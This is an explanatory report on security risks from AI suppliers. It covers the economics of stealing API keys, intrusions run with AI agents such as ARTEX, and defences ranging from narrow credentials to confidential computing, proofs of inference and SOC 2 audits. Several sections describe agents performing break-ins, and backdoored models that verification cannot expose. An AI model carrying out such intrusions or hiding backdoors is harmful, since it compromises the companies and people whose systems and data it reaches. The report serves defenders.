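| **Who can repair it** | The provider closes the entry; customers replace their keys | Each owner updates, cleans up and replaces keys | The registry removes the code; the victim cleans up | The registry removes the code; everyone who installed it cleans up |

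Targeted and untargeted attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker must learn about the victim and how likely someone is to notice. An attacker targeting one company has to understand that company, while an untargeted attack only requires an understanding of popular software. Untargeted attacks are more likely to be noticed because their code runs on more machines, and a crash on any of them could lead an engineer to investigate.

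Repair depends more on the kind of system than on whether the attack was targeted. A provider can shut an intruder out for all its customers at once. Nobody can do this for software that thousands of organisations run themselves, because the registry can stop new downloads but cannot clean machines that already have the malware. In all four cases, somebody also has to cancel the stolen credentials, and often only the customer can do so.

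How much access an attacker gains does not depend on whether the attack was targeted. A random scan can find a gateway that holds the keys to all of a company's AI systems, while a carefully planned break-in can reach a provider whose customers gave it almost no access or data.

### What an attack has to earn

Thieves who want money choose between attacking an intermediary and a library partly by how much each attack would earn. As an invented example, suppose a poisoned library reaches 20,000 installations, 10% of them yield a usable key, and each key sells for $100. The thieves collect 2,000 keys and earn $200,000.

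Suppose that an attempt to break into an intermediary succeeds only 5% of the time, but a success yields 300 keys worth $2,000 each. These keys are worth more because they belong to businesses with high spending limits. A successful break-in earns $600,000, so the average attempt earns 5% of that, or $30,000. In general, the expected profit from an attempt is

profit = *p* · *n* · *v* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *n* the number of keys, *v* the value of each key and *c* the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $50,000, the thieves lose $20,000 on average. If it costs $5,000, they make $25,000.

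At the lower price, the same $50,000 pays for ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the thieves have about a 40% chance of at least one success, and their expected profit is $250,000. All ten attempts may still fail, but a group that can afford to keep trying should make a profit in the long run.

The library still looks like the better target for a single attack, but only because the example assumes that poisoning it always works. If poisoning succeeded less than 15% of the time, the expected income from the library would fall below $30,000 too. Relatively few libraries also have both that many users and a credential an attacker could get. If breaking into intermediaries became cheaper, thieves would therefore gain an extra source of income and could still attack libraries.

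The number of installations in the example is realistic. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version released that October, though many may have been repeats. The prices and success rates are much less certain, because successful thieves do not disclose their results and failed attempts often leave no public record.

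The arithmetic also applies to some attackers better than others. A government that wants one company's documents may be willing to pay $50,000 for a 5% chance of getting them, and 2,000 keys to other companies' accounts would not give it those documents.

### How AI agents change the choice

AI agents could make attempts cheaper by doing work that skilled people used to do. According to CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026), human attackers in a company break-in investigated by Unit 42 used AI agents to finish in under ten hours what would normally take a team of professional testers about two weeks. If two weeks means 80 working hours and the cost falls in proportion, a $50,000 attempt would cost about $6,250, which is enough to turn the loss in the example into a profit.

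Unit 42's comparison measures time, however, and a faster attack isn't always cheaper, because many agents working at once can use a great deal of paid model time. Attackers can avoid this cost by using stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Bitsight's finding that stolen AI keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Keys taken in one attack can therefore be used to run the next, and the previous victim is billed for it.

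The software that directs the agents is also easier to get than it was. Anthropic argues that dangerous attackers will stand out by the program they build around a model, which lets it carry out one stage of an attack after another. Its example is a spying campaign it disrupted in November 2025. The campaign used about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic rated a medium risk, but an AI agent coordinated them. Such a program takes skill to build, but attackers no longer have to build their own. The Storm-0940 group used ARTEX, a free program that guides AI agents through a penetration test, a trial break-in meant to find weaknesses. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

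Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes Microsoft as saying that agents can work on holidays and "attempt multiple breach paths simultaneously". This should matter most for targeted attacks, because human attention used to limit how many companies a group could study individually. If an agent can read each company's error messages and adjust its approach, a group can tailor its attacks to hundreds of companies instead of a few.

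The evidence that agents made the important decisions is weaker. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* examined the ConnectWise attack using records from the security company's monitoring. It found the records consistent with Microsoft's account but described the activity as scripted tools steered by a human operator. An operator who supervises each break-in still costs money, even if the tools enter most of the commands.

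As with the October key thefts, speed alone is a poor sign of AI. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day AI-run intrusion into Amazon cloud accounts that included a burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. That is too fast for a language model to have considered each reply, so the agent had presumably started a script. Bulk thieves can also be fast without any agent. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) watched one operator run a single script from six machines over six days and steal 53 decoy Amazon credentials. The script tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft.

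Faster attempts do not always succeed either. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft's admission that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, although the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". A high failure rate would once have made such a campaign wasteful, but it matters much less if each attempt costs little. The 5% in the invented example shows how a group can profit while failing nearly every time.

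Defenders can make attacks more likely to fail by planting decoy credentials and resources. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 test runs of ARTEX in an Amazon cloud environment containing such decoys. ARTEX touched a decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. This suggests that an agent that tries everything it finds is easy to detect, although Tracebit sells decoys and ran the test itself, and an attacker could program an agent to be more careful. In the invented example, a $5,000 attempt stops being profitable once its chance of success falls below about 0.8%. To reach that point, decoys would have to stop roughly five out of every six break-ins that would otherwise succeed, which is possible only if someone acts on the alarm before the agent finds the real keys.

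An agent's targets can also attack it. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that the security firm NebuSec built seven decoys that exploited ARTEX. Six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. The decoys worked against one version of ARTEX, and its developers may well fix the weaknesses. For now, attackers who keep stolen keys within the agent's reach risk losing them to a decoy. They can guard against this by giving each agent its own isolated machine, at some extra expense.

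Untargeted attacks are becoming cheaper too. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoy servers began recording ARTEX attacks on 3 October 2026. The agents were looking for API keys on exposed LiteLLM servers and servers running Dify, a tool for building AI applications. According to Mandiant, Google disclosed in May that a criminal had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and had planned to use it on a large scale. Agents therefore do not push attackers towards intermediaries in particular, and thieves who already make money from bulk scanning may do more of it.

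The change may be clearest for small intermediaries. With a 5% chance of success and keys worth $2,000 each, an attacker earns an average of $100 per attempt for every key the intermediary holds. If an attempt costs $50,000, only intermediaries with more than 500 keys are worth attacking. At $5,000, the threshold drops to 50. A small provider with 100 business customers might once have been safe because attacking it was unprofitable, and it may not have the security staff to handle attacks now that they are profitable.

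## What a customer can limit and verify

Cheaper attacks make it more likely that one of a company's suppliers will fail. The company can limit the harm a compromised supplier could do, and it can try to verify that the supplier did what it promised. Achieving one does not ensure the other. For example, a credential that opens only one folder restricts a thief to that folder, even if nobody notices the theft, but it doesn't show whether the supplier is honest. Requiring proof that the right model answered a query would reveal a substitution, but it would not stop an intruder from copying the query.

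### Credentials, networks and spending

Tarnside's training job has to read the claim letters, so its credential should give read-only access to only the store that holds them, and expire soon after the job is due to finish. On Google's platform, this usually means attaching a customer-supplied service account. Narrow permissions protect everything the job doesn't need, such as the payroll files, but they can't protect the letters, because the job must be able to read them.

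An expiry date limits how long a stolen credential is useful. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in October 2026 started with a key that had leaked in May, which would have been useless if it had expired after a day. But the thieves whose traffic Read and McCarthy traced were testing stolen keys within half an hour of the reported theft. Even an hour may be long enough to copy a data store, and an intruder who stays on the supplier's machines can collect each new credential as it arrives.

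Tarnside can also have its cloud accept a credential only from approved networks. A rule that accepted only the breached platform's addresses would have blocked the first test in the traced case, because it came from a home internet address. The rule would not stop an intruder working from inside the platform, as one did at Fireworks on 24 October, because those requests would come from an approved address.

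A spending cap limits the cost of LLMjacking. If Tarnside normally spends $200 a day on language models and sets a hard cap of $500, thieves can add no more than about $300 a day to its bill. However, Tarnside's own service also stops once the thieves have used up the budget. Separate keys and caps for live services and experiments make this less likely. A cap does not protect data, because a thief can still read a large number of letters within the $300.

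None of these measures stops a router from changing a payment order. Tarnside can, however, compare the account number in each order with the claimant's record in its own database and refuse to pay if they differ. The check works whether the router's operator is dishonest, an intruder controls the router or the model made a mistake. A coding agent's commands are harder to check because developers have no record of the correct commands to compare them with. They can instead run the commands in an isolated environment that contains no valuable credentials.

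### Sending and keeping less data

A supplier cannot leak data that it never receives. Tarnside could replace names and bank details with codes before sending a letter to a language model, then put the real details back into the reply. Uber's drivers would have been safer if Fireworks had not had access to their licence details, though the work may have required them.

Replacing names with codes doesn't hide everything. A letter about an unusual accident in a small village can identify its writer without a name, and some of Notion's unlabelled chats could identify their writers too. A model also needs details of the injury to assess an injury claim.

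Under zero data retention, a provider promises to delete each prompt and answer once it has replied. If a provider keeps prompts for *r* days and an intruder has access for *d* days, the intruder can read roughly *r* + *d* days of prompts. A two-day intrusion would expose 32 days of prompts at a provider that keeps them for 30 days, but only two days at one that keeps none.

The customer cannot directly check that the provider deletes anything, so if the provider is dishonest, a promise to delete data protects the customer only as far as the contract does. What the promise covers also matters, as Notion found with the chats it had sent to Fireworks for sorting.

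### Pinned versions and delayed updates

To avoid a poisoned library, a company can pin its packages, which means telling the installer exactly which version of each to use. It also has to pin their dependencies, since many companies get LiteLLM as a dependency of another package.

Specifying a version number does not guarantee that a customer receives the original file. Projects that had asked for a particular version of Trivy's build component still received TeamPCP's malware. Customers can guard against this with a checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the checksum, so an installer given the correct one will reject a substituted file.

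However, a matching checksum shows only that the file is the one Tarnside recorded earlier. If that file was already malicious, Tarnside will keep installing it. Tarnside could reduce this risk by refusing any version less than seven days old. The malicious LiteLLM releases and the false PyTorch dependency were removed or blocked within that time, so Tarnside would not have installed them. It would still have installed the malicious code in event-stream, which went unnoticed for more than two months.

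The delay relies on somebody else installing the new version first and noticing any problem. It also postpones security fixes. Attackers were exploiting the August flaw in MLflow within hours of it receiving a catalogue number, and a company that stayed on version 1.140.0 of Google's SDK would have remained vulnerable to the upload hijack. Tarnside therefore needs a way to review urgent security fixes and install them early. Pinning versions in Tarnside's own systems does not affect the software its suppliers run.

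### Confidential computing

Even with all these limits in place, a supplier can still read whatever it has to process. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the customer's program in a hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version that combines Intel's TDX for processors with a confidential mode in NVIDIA's GPUs. Tarnside could use it for the car-damage model as follows.

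1. Tarnside encrypts the model with its own key and stores it with the GPU cloud, which cannot read it.
2. The provider starts a virtual machine in the enclave. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have, and it detects tampering.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode. The hardware encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and between one GPU and another.
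4. The processor signs a measurement, or fingerprint, of the software it loaded at launch, and the GPU supplies a report of its own. A signed statement of this kind is an attestation. The signatures can be traced back to keys that belong to the chip makers.
5. Tarnside compares the measurement with the value it expects. If they match, it sends its decryption key over a connection that ends inside the enclave. The GPU likewise releases the keys for its encrypted sessions only after the attestation has passed.
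6. The virtual machine decrypts the model and begins to answer queries.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute service also releases credentials only after a successful attestation.

Tarnside can interpret the measurement only if it knows the correct value, so it has to build the software itself or trust whoever publishes that value. Attestation does not show that the software is safe. A poisoned library inside the enclave could read the photographs as easily as Tarnside's own code, and an intruder who exploited a flaw after launch might leave the launch measurement unchanged.

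Protection now slows query answering only slightly. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same NVIDIA B200 machine with and without protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% throughput when answering queries. Training throughput on eight GPUs fell 10–13% because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data.

Some standard software lost 30–40% of its performance, mainly because it sent the GPU many small instructions over the encrypted link. Each instruction took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the software prepared the whole step in advance and sent it as one unit, the step took only 4% longer.

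Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but other results also show small losses. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, had measured losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure startup and attestation time or test whether the protection works.

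### Physical attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with access to the machine could defeat the protection. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard to record the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

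Intel's and AMD's chips encrypted memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result. An observer could tell when a value repeated, and the researchers used such patterns to extract cryptographic keys. Two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, had worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which the newest enclaves use. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also required control of the core of the operating system and took about three minutes.

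Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines. With one of these, an attacker can sign a false statement that a program is running in an enclave. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could also use the keys to undermine NVIDIA's protection and run AI work without any enclave. An attacker could extract a key from a server at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere.

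SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Both companies treat physical attacks as outside what these technologies promise to prevent, and noze reports a similar exclusion for sophisticated physical attacks on NVIDIA's H100. The chip makers are entitled to define their product this way, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the machine's owner, which has physical access and controls the operating system.

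Confidential computing is still good protection against a remote intruder or another tenant, since neither can normally get physical access to the server. It also makes spying harder for the provider itself, which would have to involve staff at the data centre. Customers can reduce the risk of forged attestations by accepting them only from machines that a known provider has identified as its own, though this requires some of the trust in the provider that they had hoped to avoid.

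### Signed answers and sensitive inputs

A digital signature could reveal whether a router had changed an answer. The provider would sign each answer, and Tarnside would check the signature with the provider's public key. If the router had changed the account number in a payment order, the check would fail. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a standard format for such signatures, which would tie a model's name to the provider's identity and the time. It is an individual draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, which has not adopted it.

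The signature has to cover the prompt as well as the answer to be useful against a router. Otherwise the router could change the question or return an old answer to a different question. Routers that convert answers to another format would also have to pass on the signed original. A signature cannot expose a dishonest provider because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, it is only a statement by the party under suspicion. A provider could substitute a cheaper model and sign its answer with the expensive model's name.

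If the customer supplied the model, it can test whether the host has altered it. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, proposed choosing inputs whose answers are especially sensitive to the model's weights. For a model *f* with weights *θ*, a small change Δ*θ* alters the answer to an input *x* by roughly

*f*(*x*; *θ* + Δ*θ*) − *f*(*x*; *θ*) ≈ (∂*f*/∂*θ*) · Δ*θ*.

The customer looks for inputs that make the derivative ∂*f*/∂*θ* large but resemble ordinary inputs, so that the host cannot easily recognise the test. A weight has no effect on an answer if it leads to an inactive neuron, so the customer also picks a set of inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible. It records the model's answers to these inputs before uploading it, then sends the same inputs to the host and compares the answers.

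He et al. detected more than 99% of alterations to a model using fewer than ten queries. An ordinary accuracy test can miss much larger changes. For example, they cite a compression method that shrank an image classifier to one forty-ninth of its size while reducing accuracy by only 0.33%.

The test would suit Tarnside's hosted claims model, because Tarnside has the original. It doesn't work for a commercial model whose weights the customer has never held, and it cannot detect a backdoor that was already there when the customer recorded the answers. A host could also evade the test by keeping the original model and using it to answer any queries that looked like tests.

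Language model answers are also hard to verify because they can vary slightly between machines even without tampering, and providers usually choose words partly at random. Methods such as *DiFR* (2025) are designed to allow for this variation and can work well for open models, but the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. As Song notes, a customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, and the provider may have added hidden instructions to the prompt.

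### Proofs that a stated model ran

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check the provider's work without having the weights or repeating the calculation. The *Sable* system (Solberg, 2026) proves that an open model produced a whole answer.

1. Someone publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. Anyone can recompute it from the public weights. The customer must not take it from the provider, which could supply the fingerprint of a different model.
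2. The provider runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and specifies every rounding step. Ordinary models use decimal approximations whose last digits can depend on the order of the additions, and one different digit can change a word and everything after it.
3. When the answer is complete, the prover runs the model over the whole text once and commits to the intermediate results. It cannot change them afterwards.
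4. The prover and verifier repeatedly reduce a claim about an enormous sum to a smaller one by substituting random numbers, until they reach a value that the verifier can check. In practice, a hash of the earlier steps supplies the random numbers, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages.

Step 4 uses a method called sumcheck. If the original claim is false, it passes with a probability of at most

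*n* · *d* / |*F*|,

where *n* is the number of rounds, *d* is the highest power of any variable in the sum and |*F*| is the number of values from which the random numbers come. *Sable* uses about 2¹²⁴ values, so for a sum with 30 rounds and *d* = 3, the chance of missing a false claim is less than 1 in 2¹¹⁷. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the complete system, before allowing for repeated attempts.

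Proving used to be far too slow for large models. The following table gives published times from 2024 to 2026. Solberg supplies the figures for *zkLLM*, *Sable*, FlashProve and *zkGPT*, and the other two come from *DiFR* and noze. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a way to catch providers that secretly use smaller models.

| Year | System and model | Parameters (weights) | Text covered | Proving time |
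|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *zkLLM*, Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| 2025 | *zkGPT*, GPT-2 | 124 million | Not stated | 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor |
| 2025 | Compiler by Chen and colleagues, Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 token | About 2,646 seconds |
| 2025 | Preprint cited by noze, Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1 token | 150 seconds on one processor core |
| 2026 | *Sable*, Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
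| 2026 | *Sable*, Qwen3 | 30.5 billion, 3.3 billion used per token | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 seconds |
| 2026 | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | About 400 billion, 16 billion used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds |

The table is only a rough guide to progress because the hardware and the guarantees differ, but it does show why some older estimates were too pessimistic. Once an answer is complete, a prover can check all its tokens in one run of the model, as *Sable* does, and Solberg lists *zkLLM*'s 803 seconds as covering 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* repeats a calculation that instead multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, which gives 18 days for *zkLLM* to prove a 2,000-token answer.

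*Sable* still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove the 32.5-billion-parameter model's work as to do it, and about 90 times as long as a widely used fast server would take to do the work. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, takes up 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proving every answer would be too expensive, but spot checks are affordable. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers. If Tarnside receives the answers, then picks 60 at random and asks for proofs, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, at a cost of about $3.84. It would have to treat a refusal to provide a proof as a failed check.

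The provider also has to serve the whole-number version of the model. For Qwen2.5, this version's top-ranked token matched the original's 86.3% of the time when both were given the same preceding text. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Each *Sable* proof also reveals a few values derived from the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. This doesn't matter for an open model, but it rules out *Sable* for a company that keeps its weights secret.

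FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs of inference as a way to detect a routing service that has substituted another model or an attacker who has altered the text. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that proofs could also expose tampering by insiders, which gives developers their own reason to want them.

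Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving an answer used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, one GPU proved 111 tokens a second when it handled 24 requests together, but only 17 when it handled one.

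FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting covers every token in a reply but applies a looser test. Neither setting detects whether a provider has cut a reply short. Anthropic has used a proof-checking program to verify the protocol, but does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

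Song objects that FlashProve and several older systems prove a whole-number approximation of the model rather than the model providers normally run. *FlashProve-Next* lets the provider run its usual software and proves a random sample of the steps. If a fraction *σ* of the work is wrong and the proof covers *k* random steps, the probability of catching the provider is 1 − (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*. The default settings guarantee detection only when at least half the work or half the tokens are wrong, so a provider could do almost half the work incorrectly every time without being caught. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much proving work. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

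Much faster checks exist for customers who can accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the provider commits to a model's intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. *zkLLM* took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. Checking one path could expose a provider that regularly runs a different model, but would probably miss a small change elsewhere in the network.

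### What a correct run leaves open

A proof of inference shows that certain weights produced a certain answer. If those weights contain a backdoor, the proof is still valid when an input triggers it. Snoogle, the invented company that planted an undetectable backdoor in a bank's loan classifier, could prove that its classifier had made every decision, including those the backdoor changed.

Proofs can also cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the calculations for a 512-token sample of training text in 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the larger model's rate, a million tokens would take about 71 hours, so a customer would probably check only a sample.

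Even a complete proof of training would show only that the trainer had run the agreed program on the agreed data. If someone had altered Tarnside's claim letters beforehand, training on them correctly would carry the alteration into the model. Likewise, if the customer had approved a library without noticing that it adds a backdoor through the loss calculation, running the library correctly would put the backdoor in the model. The customer has to check separately where the data and code came from, who could change them and whether they contain anything suspicious.

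These proofs also do nothing for confidentiality. A provider can run exactly the right model, prove it and keep a copy of the prompt.

### Audits and SOC 2

Most customers rely on auditors instead of cryptography. Under SOC 2, a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an independent accountant examines the controls a company says it has, such as removing former employees' access, reviewing changes to software and responding to alarms. Every report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing.

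A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor normally tests only a sample, so if a company has forgotten to cancel one of 200 old keys, an auditor who checks 25 of them has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Such an audit could easily have missed LiteLLM's forgotten key.

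The company also decides which of its systems the SOC 2 report describes, and it can leave out its suppliers' controls. An inference provider could therefore have a good report that doesn't cover the GPU cloud it runs on, and an intruder reached Fireworks for the second time through its GPU cloud. SOC 2 doesn't require the auditor to look for backdoors in a model or check which model answered a query, and a report on last year's controls can't rule out a later break-in.

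Even so, an audit can reveal carelessness that a customer could not see from outside, and companies often fix problems before the auditor arrives. Tarnside should ask for the full report and read the list of failed tests, the excluded suppliers and the duties left to customers, because a logo on the provider's website does not include these details.

### Running the model in-house

A company that runs an open model on its own machines does not have to trust an inference provider or router, and it shares no hardware with other tenants. Its prompts stay on its premises, and nobody else can replace the model without its knowledge. For Tarnside's most sensitive letters, this removes more risk than any promise or proof from a supplier.

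A company that runs a downloaded model itself still depends on shared libraries, and it has to protect them itself. In March 2026, malware reached many organisations that ran the LiteLLM package themselves, but not LiteLLM's hosted customers. The downloaded model may also contain a backdoor or, in a format such as pickle, ordinary malicious code.

Running a system in-house adds the risk of the customer's own mistakes. Some owners of the exposed LiteLLM gateways that Shriki studied ran their own router instead of using a commercial one, but strangers could use it because it accepted a default key or required none. A company that cannot install updates quickly, watch its logs and replace keys at short notice may be safer with a competent provider.

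In-house hosting works best when the machines don't need the internet. The March malware in LiteLLM had to send stolen credentials to an outside address, and a rule allowing the server to contact only a few approved addresses would have blocked the transfer. A company can apply the same rule to rented machines, so renting a whole server with strict network rules is a reasonable compromise for a customer with skilled staff but no GPUs.

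### Which defence helps against which threat

The table assumes that the customer has set up each defence correctly. "Provider" includes routers except where the table says otherwise.

| Defence | Dishonest provider | Breached provider | Another tenant | Poisoned library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit what it can open | Limit what a thief can open, and for how long | Same as for a breach | Limit what the malware can steal |
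| Network rules for credentials | No help from approved addresses | Block use from elsewhere | Block use from elsewhere, unless tenants share an address | Block use of stolen keys from elsewhere |
| Spending caps | Little help if the provider enforces them | Limit the bill | Limit the bill | Limit the bill |
| Sending less data | Reduces what it can read | Reduces what can leak | Reduces what can leak | No help where the full data remains |
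| Zero data retention | Only a promise | Protects old prompts, not live ones | Protects old prompts, not live ones | No help |
| Pinning, checksums and a delay | No help | No help | No help | Avoid many malicious releases, but can delay fixes |
| Confidential computing | Helps, except against physical attacks | Strong against remote intruders | Strong | No help inside the enclave |
| Signed answers | Reveal a router's changes, not a model provider's | Help only if the signing key is safe | Help only if the signing key is safe | No help |
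| Sensitive-input tests | Reveal changes to a customer's own model | Same | Same | Reveal only changes made after the upload |
| Proofs of inference | Reveal a substituted model, not copied data | Same | Same | No help if the approved model or code is bad |
| SOC 2 report | Weak evidence | Some evidence of good routine security | Some evidence, if the report covers tenant separation | Some evidence about the provider's updates |
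| In-house hosting | Removes the provider | Removes the provider, but the customer's own systems can be breached | Removes other tenants | No help without pinning and network limits |
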